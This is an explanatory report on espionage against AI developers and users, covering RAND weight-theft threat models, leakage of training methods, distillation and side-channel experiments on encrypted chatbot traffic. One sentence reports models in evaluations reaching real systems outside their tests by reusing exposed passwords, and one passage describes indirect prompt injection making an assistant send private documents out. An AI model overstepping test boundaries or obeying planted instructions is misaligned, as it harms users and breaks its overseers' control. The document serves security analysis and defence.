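# Intelligence Collection Against AI Systems and the People Who Build and Use Them

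## What there is to learn about an AI system, and who tries to learn it

Intelligence collection means gathering information about a target, openly or covertly, to help someone make a decision. Whoever gathers the information is the collector. Governments have long collected against one another's armies and weapons programmes. Over roughly the past five years, governments, companies and criminals have directed more of this effort at artificial intelligence (AI) models, the machines that run them, the traffic to and from those machines, and the people who build and use them. The target is usually an AI-supported system rather than a model alone. Such a system is a tool, network or weapon that relies on an AI model, together with its hardware, data, connections and users.

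Private companies own much of this technology. David Feith testified to Congress that during the Cold War the most sensitive American technology sat largely in government laboratories, military facilities and classified programmes. He said an "extraordinary share" of it now sits in AI companies, chip factories, cloud platforms and data centres, and he expects Chinese intelligence to follow it there. In July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies", the firms that build the most capable models (*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, Defense One, 2026).

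### One request, from the user to the chip and back

Suppose a lawyer at an energy company asks an AI assistant to summarise a draft pipeline contract. The lawyer types the question into an application, such as a web page or phone app, and attaches the file. Anyone who controls the lawyer's computer can already read both. The application then adds material the lawyer never sees: standing instructions from the firm that built the assistant, earlier parts of the conversation, and perhaps passages from a mailbox or shared folder that the assistant can search. A collector who obtained all of this would learn the question, the hidden instructions and which data sources the assistant can reach.

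The application sends the bundle to the model's provider through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program requests work from another. The request crosses the office network, an internet provider and often several other carriers. Transport encryption protects it along the way, because the two ends agree on a secret key and encode the content so that nobody in between can read it. An observer can still see the network addresses at each end and the time and approximate size of each packet of data. So a passive observer, who records traffic without altering it, could learn that someone at the energy company uses this provider, at what hours and how heavily. Experiments are needed to determine whether packet sizes and timing also reveal the subject of the conversation.

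The provider's server makes the text readable again, checks the customer's account, and may screen the request for misuse. It then splits the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and produces. Three English words make about four tokens on average. The same machines usually serve many customers at once, and they may keep the results of earlier work to save time. Two kinds of collector matter here. An insider, who has legitimate access and uses it to collect for themselves or someone else, might read stored conversations. A fellow customer might infer something about another customer's requests from how fast the server answers.

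The heavy computation runs on an accelerator chip, a processor built to do many multiplications at once. Its memory holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The chip uses the weights and the tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The server's software picks one and adds it to the text, and the chip repeats the calculation for the following token. Anyone who could read the chip's memory could copy the weights. Someone who could only get near the chip might still measure its power use or stray radio waves, which vary with the work it is doing. Both are side channels, which leak information through a computation's physical effects or timing rather than its output.

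Most chat services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready, so that the lawyer can start reading at once. Streaming produces many small packets whose sizes and timing depend partly on the words inside. If the assistant can also act, for instance by sending an email or running a program, its answer triggers more traffic to other services.

Some systems have a shorter path. A drone or a security camera may carry a small model, with the weights, the instructions and the chip in one casing. This leaves less traffic to intercept, but anyone who obtains the device can study all three for as long as they like.

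### What the parts are worth

Analysts discuss the weights more than any other target. The American research organisation RAND (2024) explained why in *Securing AI Model Weights*: they condense everything that went into training, including data, computing power and technique. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs far less: computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. By 2024 at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked beyond recall; RAND pointed to press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. It helps the defender that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, because a bulk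 copy is easier to notice than a stolen memo. Where a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, there is no longer any point in guarding a particular copy, and a collector's interest moves to the other objects.

Training methods are far smaller and harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, defines them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years old needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result. This rate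 is an average over the whole field, including published work, so it does not measure the value of any single secret.

Training data is worth collecting too, and a collector can get it from the model itself. Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that finding or creating datasets that actually improve a model has become a major part of cutting-edge research. One way to get such data is distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The collector sends requests through the ordinary interface and keeps the answers, so no break-in is needed.

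Hidden instructions are less valuable by themselves. They can show how a firm has set up its product, including what the assistant must refuse and which tools it can call, which helps a competitor copy the product or an attacker plan the next step. Users' questions may matter more to a state intelligence service than anything about the model, because they reveal what the users are working on and don't yet know. A rival bidder who saw the pipeline lawyer's request, for example, would learn that a deal is close and which clauses are causing trouble.

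Governments also want to know what purposes AI systems serve and where they fail. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Thomas Mulligan (2026) lists AI topics that should interest readers of intelligence, including military uses, the place of AI in critical infrastructure, the performance of frontier models, their security, new sources of training data and incidents in which developers lost control of a system. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, doubts that officers in the field would recognise such information, because so much of it is in unfamiliar jargon. He mainly recommends what collectors should do and makes few claims about what they are doing now. Knowledge of a weakness keeps its value for a long time, since an intelligence service can hold it in reserve until an opponent depends on the system.

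People with access can lead a collector to almost all of this. Mulligan writes that the usual motives of a human source (money, ideology, compromise and ego) apply to AI workers too, but that many are also conflicted about their work. Some would care little about rivalry between states but a great deal about whether AI is safe, and a recruiter could appeal to that. Companies also report approaches through the hiring process. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic told investors that job seekers using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, but this statement also describes past events. Anthropic has also been hiring more people for counterintelligence, which is work to detect, deceive or stop a collector. *The hottest job in AI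 right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reproduces workforce data from Reuters that show 9 such hires in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. These figures reflect the company's level of concern, and perhaps its growth, more than the number of attempts to spy on it.

### The collection disciplines

Intelligence services sort their work by where the information comes from. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a page from the office that coordinates the American services, lists six disciplines: signals, imagery, measurement and signature, human, open-source and geospatial intelligence. The table below includes geospatial intelligence under imagery, because it combines imagery with mapping, and adds the exploitation of captured equipment, which armed forces often treat as a separate discipline. Each row gives one object suited to the discipline, though most disciplines can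 reach several.

| Discipline | In plain words | An object it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Intercepting communications between people, between machines, or both | Users' questions, from traffic between application and server |
| Measurement of emissions | Measuring physical effects such as heat, power use or stray radio waves | A model's architecture or weights, from the chip that runs it |
| Imagery | Pictures from satellites, aircraft or the ground | The purpose of a system, from the site or vehicle that houses it |
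| Open sources | Material that anyone can lawfully reach, such as papers, job adverts, code and social media | The people with access, from their public profiles |
| Human sources | Information from people, whether or not they know who is asking | Training methods, from those who use them daily |
| Captured equipment | Taking apart a device that the collector has bought, found or seized | The weaknesses of a model on board a drone or camera |

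Overt collectors, such as military attachés and debriefers, do most human intelligence collection, according to ODNI, despite its reputation for secrecy. In the AI industry, human collection can mean asking a question after a conference talk or paying an agent inside a laboratory.

Querying a model doesn't fit any category on the list well. Someone who extracts a model's hidden instructions, or collects its answers for distillation, doesn't intercept communications or recruit anyone. This most resembles elicitation, the old practice of getting someone to disclose things in conversation, except that the collector can automate the queries and repeat them millions of times.

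### Collection, sabotage and the traces they leave

Collection differs from sabotage, which changes the target. Security engineers make the same distinction between confidentiality (keeping information secret) and integrity and availability (keeping a system correct and running). In War on the Rocks' *Protecting American Investments in AI*, Brian Drake, a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, describes both the theft of trade secrets, which is collection, and data poisoning, a form of sabotage in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from so that it later gives wrong results. One break-in can serve both purposes, and the victim may not know at first whether it was collection, sabotage or both.

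Collection can be passive or active. A passive collector records traffic or emissions without altering anything, while an active one interacts with the target, for example by sending it queries, planting a device, logging in with a stolen password or approaching an employee. Indirect prompt injection is an active method specific to AI assistants. The collector hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an assistant that reads it follows them as if they came from its user, for instance by sending private documents to an outside address. This interferes with the assistant's behaviour, but it counts here as collection because its purpose is to obtain information. Active methods usually yield more than passive ones but leave more traces, such as log entries, invoices or an employee who remembers being approached. Passive recording may leave nothing for the victim to find, which limits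 what anyone can know about how common it is.

### States, companies and criminals

American officials and reporters mostly name China. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relays a *New York Times* investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, that also names Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has said foreign services are targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people". Most of the public record is American, and it mostly describes Americans as victims. Mulligan's article is a useful corrective because it advises CIA officers to pursue AI targets abroad aggressively.

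State, commercial and criminal collectors tend to want different things. A state service may want to know what a rival's military does with AI, or what officials ask a chatbot. It may be able to compel a telephone company to help, or wait years for an agent to gain access. A company mostly wants to improve its own product. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based AI companies of large-scale distillation from American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes this as a way to gain abilities without paying the full cost of developing them. Criminal groups look for whatever they can sell or use for extortion.

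The categories overlap. Soon after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Drake argued that Russian intelligence works through criminal hackers because it can disown them, and that Russian and Chinese state money reaches young AI companies through venture capital funds. An investor with a board seat can openly ask for confidential information. In such cases, identifying who collected the information does not show whom they collected it for.

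### Possible and observed collection

A method of collection is possible if somebody has shown that it works under stated conditions. It is observed if there is evidence that a collector used it against a real target. Intelligence services may never use a method that works in a laboratory, because bribing an engineer is cheaper. Known cases include only the collection that somebody caught, and a service may use a method for years before any outsider publishes it.

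Threat models, in which analysts list the routes a collector might take, mix the two. RAND listed a route if there was public evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented considered the method new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that remain secret. All three criteria are reasonable, but an outsider can check only the public evidence. The main bias in a threat model comes from the people consulted, who know best the attacks they have already encountered.

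Laboratory experiments are biased towards success because researchers choose the model, the amount of background noise and the range of questions to be told apart, and journals seldom publish failed attacks. Security tests of commercial products are closer to real use, but each applies to only one version, which the vendor may have fixed before anyone reads the result. Surveys of exposed data count documents, servers or passwords that anyone could have found, but usually do not show whether a collector ever looked.

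Providers' logs record real activity, often on a large scale, but only activity that reaches the provider. Someone recording encrypted traffic at an internet exchange would not appear in them. Detection also depends on rules that a careful collector will try to avoid triggering. Providers decide what to publish, and some have a commercial or political interest in how serious the threat looks.

Press reports favour dramatic cases. Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr (2026) observe in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* that espionage against companies rarely makes the news as it did in November 2026, when US officials' suspicions about a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became public. China has denied any espionage in that case, and Huang has told Congress that he does not believe she was a spy. Court records are more reliable because lawyers contest them and judges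 rule on them, but an indictment is still an allegation, and prosecutors may avoid cases that would expose secret sources. Official counts depend on who has to report and what the agency accepts as an incident, so a rise can reflect an increase in either spying or reporting.

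## Threat models: which routes analysts expect collectors to use

To build a threat model, an analyst picks an asset to protect and imagines an attacker with a certain amount of money, skill and time. The analyst then traces the routes that attacker could take to the asset and estimates what each would require. Suppose the asset is the weights of a new model and the attacker is a criminal group with a million dollars. The group could trick an engineer into giving up a password, use it to enter the office network, find an account with wider permissions and copy the weights. It could also bribe the engineer. A defender has to consider both routes, because a better password system wouldn't prevent a bribe.

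Analysts can easily misjudge what an attack costs. In an example from RAND, an analyst estimates that a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. But a state service that already has such a flaw can use it repeatedly, and across fifty targets the cost is $10,000 each. A company that thinks it is too small to justify a half-million-dollar operation may therefore be mistaken.

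### RAND's catalogue of routes to the weights

RAND applied this method to model weights in its 2024 report. Its catalogue has 38 routes in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw (4 routes)
- using someone's existing passwords or keys (4)
- breaking the system that controls access (4)
- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and less secure copy of the data (3)
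- routes specific to AI, such as flaws in machine learning software, or distillation (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and physical side channels (3)
- physical access to the machines, from a planted device to a military takeover (7)
- suppliers of equipment, software or services (3)
- human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job (5)

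Most of the list would apply to any company with a valuable secret. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

RAND defined five classes of attacker, based on the size of a single operation, to work out who could use which route. It also defined five security levels, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The table lists a few of the measures each level adds to those below it.

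| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker | Measures the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | Access logs, a second login step besides the password |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
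| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, industrial spies; also insiders | Software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Many state services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four layers |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

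Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and lets a remote party verify which software is running. Many of the experts RAND consulted named it, independently of one another, as a next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. RAND also concluded that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Insiders fall in class 3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate, so a company that has reached only level 2 has not prepared for insiders, one of its biggest risks.

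These judgements come from interviews with 32 people, supplemented by published sources and workshops. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Six were information security specialists from government national security bodies, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND asked the interviewees to score each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score was a rough estimate of the chance that one operation by the most capable attacker in the class would succeed against an average technology company with level 1 security. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed further steps to copy them.

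The numbers are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so RAND describes the published figures as a "center of mass" of opinion. RAND also showed the experts its draft scores and asked for corrections, which tends to pull answers towards the draft. However, it rejected any claim that a route was infeasible for a class of attacker known to have used it.

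The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed about physical access, suppliers, human sources and what states can do, and especially about side channels and large stockpiles of undisclosed software flaws. On the AI-specific routes, they agreed mainly that nobody knew the answer. The scores are therefore least reliable for state services, the attackers that worry governments most. Some experts thought the level 3 defences would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

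Eight of the 38 routes were scored as likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals can reasonably ignore those eight, but it will be exposed to all of them if a state targets it.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

Limiting the rate at which data can leave a building protects model weights because the file is so large. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only outbound connection carries one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days of uninterrupted copying. The limit does little to protect notes on how the developer trained the model, because a ten-kilobyte page would pass through the same connection in a hundredth of a second, and an engineer who remembers the page doesn't need the connection.

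Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the RAND method to this kind of knowledge. They kept the nine categories and five classes of attacker but arrived at 44 routes, six of them new. Five of the new routes involve listening, watching or asking: drawing an insight out of a person in conversation, approaching former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker corrupts training data so that a model later reveals its developer's methods.

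A short, simple idea is easier to steal than a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. An idea that many engineers need for their daily work can leak through more people. Outsiders can work out some ideas, but not others, from a product's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

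Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train models with it. A thief who has those can apply the method to every later model they train. A criminal group without them would have to sell the method to someone who has them.

The study draws on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco attended by ten experts, written contributions from another ten, and individual interviews with eight experts. Participants considered human intelligence the most serious threat, and they worried as much about employees who talk too freely at conferences and parties as about recruited agents. They rated several routes as feasible even for a hobbyist with $1,000: exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff, and tampering with the open-source software that AI developers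 use. These routes succeed because of the defender's mistakes and require little skill. Participants also had a newer worry, that companies' internal AI tools, such as a coding assistant that can search the whole codebase, may show employees work they don't have permission to see.

Three of the twenty participants specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. A different mix might have produced a different ranking. The study offers some evidence of this. Experts with a conventional cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofing and shielding against stray radio waves were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential.

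Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing the knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. Level 4 separates the compartments with encryption and adds strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and deliberately false documents that reveal who leaked them. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, and some staff might have to live on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, so these rules would slow their work. The experts didn't dispute that strong protection requires slower research, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights justifies the delay.

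### A catalogue of techniques, and intelligence for attacks on military AI

RAND's lists focus on the theft of model weights. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a broader public catalogue called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking. RAND consulted both catalogues for its 2024 report but did not adopt their structure, because it wanted to keep to weight theft and avoid extra terminology.

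ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's immediate goal. Reconnaissance means learning about a target before attacking it, for example by reading its research papers, searching its websites or probing its systems. Collection happens after the attacker has gained access, and means gathering models, datasets and documents to take away. MITRE attaches case studies to techniques and labels each study an incident, in which someone attacked a real target, or an exercise, in which researchers demonstrated the attack. One case is enough for a technique to be included, so even an entry backed by an incident doesn't show that the technique is common.

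Reconnaissance matters particularly for attacks meant to make a military model fail. An adversarial attack is a change to an input, often a small one, calculated to cause a mistake, such as a painted pattern that leads a drone's camera to miss a vehicle. The most direct way to calculate it is to get a copy of the model's weights, perhaps from a captured drone, and work out which changes to the image would lower the model's confidence fastest. Without the weights, an attacker can send the model many images and watch how its answers change, but this requires access to the answers, which an attacker cannot get from an enemy drone. The attacker can also build a substitute model and hope that a pattern which fools the substitute also fools the original, but building a good imitation requires enough knowledge of the real model, its training images and its camera. On this argument, anyone who wants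 to fool a military model must first collect intelligence about it.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. This is partly because the attacker has to know so much, and partly because simpler methods of concealment are often cheaper and work better. Carefully calculated attacks therefore require intelligence about the target model, but an army that covers its tanks with netting may defeat the camera without knowing which model is behind it. In that case, intelligence is useful mainly for finding out which cheap measures work.

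An attacker also needs to know less if the military system is adapted from a model whose weights anyone can download. The public model is a good substitute for the military one, and the attacker only has to learn which public model was used.

### Whether the 2024 rankings still hold

RAND ranked attackers by budget rather than estimating what each route costs, and it assumed that skill rises with money. In its ranking, an attacker with $1,000 has limited training, while one with $10 million has a hundred professionals. AI models that can break into networks weaken that assumption.

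In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a much better protected network, Zero Energy, without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network so far. In earlier tests, the institute had left a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy and had security experts review the design (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

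GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

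Several conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, they began roughly where an intruder with a first foothold would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That left the models less to search, but it also removed many usual ways in, such as tricking an employee.

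Even so, $168 is about a sixth of the budget that RAND gave its weakest class of attacker, and it covers only the use of the model. A real collector would also need a way into the network, a way to stay hidden and, above all, a capable model without safeguards. A state could train its own, and a criminal group could modify one with downloadable weights, though the best of those are some months behind the leading models. A collector could also steal a leading model's weights and run it without the developer's controls. Models that are good at hacking are therefore more attractive targets for the theft that RAND was writing about.

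Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. These models may still be unable to do some of what RAND attributed only to well-funded states.

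Ranking attackers by money probably no longer works for one kind of operation, moving through an unmonitored company network. A small group with the right model can now do work that RAND assumed would take a team of professionals. The test provides no evidence that bribery, job applications under false names or physical break-ins have become cheaper. It also does not measure how the models would fare against level 3 or 4 security, where people and software look for unusual activity and weights can leave the building only slowly, if at all. If anything, it strengthens the case for those measures, because companies can no longer safely rely on the difficulty of the work to keep unskilled attackers out.

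### What expert judgement cannot supply

A threat model ranks routes by how likely an operation is to succeed, without accounting for how often collectors try, so a defender who relies only on the ranking could prepare for the wrong route. Suppose a route works only 2% of the time, but collectors attempt it 100 times a year against similar companies. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A route that works half the time but that collectors try only once in ten years has a 5% chance of success in any given year.

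RAND warned that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, and it found that its experts disagreed even more about how often attackers use each route than about whether the route works. The experts could not settle the question from experience because each had seen a different part of the record. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An expert who knows of some secret attacks may not know how many others there were.

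It is unclear how better AI tools will affect which routes collectors use. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the British government's National Cyber Security Centre judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity, and unlikely that it will change attackers' goals. But as of September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without any comparable rise in observed attacks. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the new models, or they may have used them without anyone noticing. In security evaluations that summer, models from four large developers reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These were accidents during testing, so they do not show how often collectors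 do the same.

Estimating a frequency requires counting attempts, including failed ones, against a known number of targets over a known period. RAND did not ask the experts in either study for such a count, and few of them could have given one.

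## Experiments on encrypted traffic between users and AI services

Encryption leaves the size and timing of packets visible. Since 2024, several teams have recorded their own conversations with AI models and trained software to infer from these traces what a conversation was about, which model replied, or what kind of assistant the user had. All the teams assume a passive observer somewhere between the user and the service, such as an internet provider, a government with access to one, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

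### Why encryption hides words but not their lengths

Most encrypted web traffic uses ciphers that scramble a message without rounding its length up. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, put the relationship as follows, where C is a small constant overhead:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The length of a long document sent in one piece reveals little about its contents, because countless texts have the same length. Streaming reveals more, because the service sends each token in its own packet.

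Suppose the pipeline lawyer asks who pays if construction finishes late, and the assistant replies, "The buyer bears that risk." Assume that each word is one token, including any space before it, and that the full stop is a separate token. The six tokens then have 3, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters. If each packet carries one token and 100 bytes of overhead, the observer records packets of 103, 106, 106, 105, 105 and 101 bytes. The observer can learn the overhead by opening an account and sending the service a few messages, then subtract it to get the six token lengths. Some services send the whole reply so far in each packet, so the observer can get the same lengths from the difference in size between one packet and the next. An older kind of cipher that works in 16-byte blocks would have rounded all six packets up to 112 bytes.

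The lengths narrow the sentence down but don't determine it. "The owner keeps your land." and "The court finds both void." also have this pattern.

### From word lengths to sentences

The number of possible sentences grows quickly. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence with two gaps, for a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, which has about 800,000 grammatical solutions. They treated the problem as translation from a sequence of lengths into English. They trained one language model to guess the opening segment of a reply, usually about a sentence, and another to guess each later segment, using the previous guess as context. The training data came from a public collection of GPT-4's replies to general questions, with 10,000 replies held back for testing.

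The method works because an AI assistant's replies often open with the same stock phrases, introduce lists in the same way and include the same warnings. When Weiss and colleagues trained the model on ordinary web text instead of an assistant's replies, its success rate on opening segments fell from about 55% to 5%. A collector therefore needs samples of the target assistant's writing, which any paying customer can get.

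The final version of the paper reports accurately reconstructing 27% of replies and inferring the topic of 53%. An earlier version reported 29% and 55%, and its detailed results show that these figures cover only the opening segments of replies. Over whole replies, the success rate was 38%, and the model recovered only 0.3% letter for letter. The definition of success was also generous. A separate model rated the similarity between the original and the guess on a scale from −1 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted. One pair scored 0.53 even though the real reply was about foods that help with mental focus and productivity, and the guess was about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation. That guess would be enough for a collector who only wants to know that somebody asked about diet, but a rival bidder would need much more detail from the lawyer's conversation.

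In recordings of real services, the team succeeded on 53% of opening segments from custom assistants in OpenAI's marketplace and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot when those services were not grouping tokens. The rate was 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. These figures are from early 2024, and both companies have since changed how they send replies.

### Recognising one topic among many

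Pairing tokens made sentences much harder to recover. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, gave their software the easier task of deciding whether a conversation was about one particular subject.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic and had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" For comparison, they took 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, on subjects such as rainbows, plant cells and coding courses. They put the questions to 28 models through the providers' streaming interfaces, sending each sensitive phrasing 100 times and each background question once, and recorded packet sizes and the gaps between packets. They then trained three kinds of classifier, using decision trees, a neural network for sequences and a small language model. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of the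 training data so that they could test the classifiers on new wording.

McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by its average precision (the share of alarms that are right) across all levels of recall (the share of true cases that raise an alarm). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that guesses scores about 50% in this experiment. The most exposed model was Mistral Large, at 100.0% after rounding, followed by a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's servers and xAI's Grok 3 mini, both at 99.9%. Thirteen of the 28 models scored 98% or more. Amazon's Nova Lite was the least exposed, at 71.2%, and three Gemini models from Google scored between 82% and 84%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the recordings were made before the providers' fixes.

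About half of the test conversations were on the sensitive topic, a higher share than any real observer could expect. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to traffic with 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision when catching between 5% and 20% of the targets, and for eight of those models, they projected the same precision when catching half of the targets.

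### How many of the alarms would be false

The projection follows from a short formula. For every target conversation, a classifier with recall r raises r correct alarms on average. If f is its false-alarm rate, the 10,000 background conversations produce 10,000f false ones. So:

precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

Suppose a classifier catches 10% of the targets and raises one false alarm in 11,716 background conversations, the number McDonald and Bar Or collected for each model. If there are 10,000 background conversations for every target, it raises about 0.85 false alarms for every 0.1 targets it catches, so its precision is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 10%. The reported 100% precision therefore depends on having seen no false alarms in the entire background collection.

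The test set was smaller still, probably about 2,343 background conversations. McDonald and Bar Or don't give the number, but it can be worked out from their results. Four models have a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall and exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. Solving the formula for f at 10.5% precision gives one false alarm in roughly 2,350 conversations, and a fifth of 11,716 is 2,343. Another recurring result, 2.3% precision at 10% recall, fits the same number. Precision falls from 100% to 10.5% with nothing in between because the lowest false-alarm rate above zero that a test this size can measure is about one in 2,343. McDonald and Bar Or repeated the trial with different random splits, but this added no new background questions.

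| One false alarm in | Precision at 10% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,343 conversations | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| 11,716 conversations | 10.5% | 37% |
| 100,000 conversations | 50% | 83% |
| 900,000 conversations | 90% | 98% |

A classifier that averages one false alarm per 2,343 background conversations has a 37% chance of producing none in a test of that many. The projection would then show 100% precision at 10% recall, when the true precision is 2.3%. To be 95% confident that precision is at least 90% at that recall, researchers would need to test about 2.7 million background conversations without a false alarm.

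McDonald and Bar Or call their figures projections and advise reading them conservatively. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), includes the same caveat, but it also claims that a government agency or internet provider "could reliably identify users" who ask about sensitive topics, which a test on about 2,300 background conversations can't support.

The method can still help a collector, because it narrows the search from one real case in 10,000 conversations to one in 44 alarms, and the flagged people can be checked in other ways. The 10,000-to-1 ratio is also an assumption. If the observer is watching a firm that specialises in financial crime, and one conversation in a hundred is on the topic, the share of the classifier's alarms that are correct rises from 2.3% to about 70%. Several conversations from the same person would also help, although the errors may repeat, because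 someone who often asks about tax evasion could trigger the same false alarm every week. With 121,111 recorded conversations from one model, GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, accuracy was still rising as the training set grew.

### Recovering both sides of a conversation

By late 2025 many services were sending several tokens per packet, but some observers could still work out token lengths. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) found that DeepSeek's API sent one to three tokens at a time and repeated about 264 bytes of overhead for each. An 804-byte packet must therefore hold three tokens totalling 12 characters, because 804 − 3 × 264 = 12.

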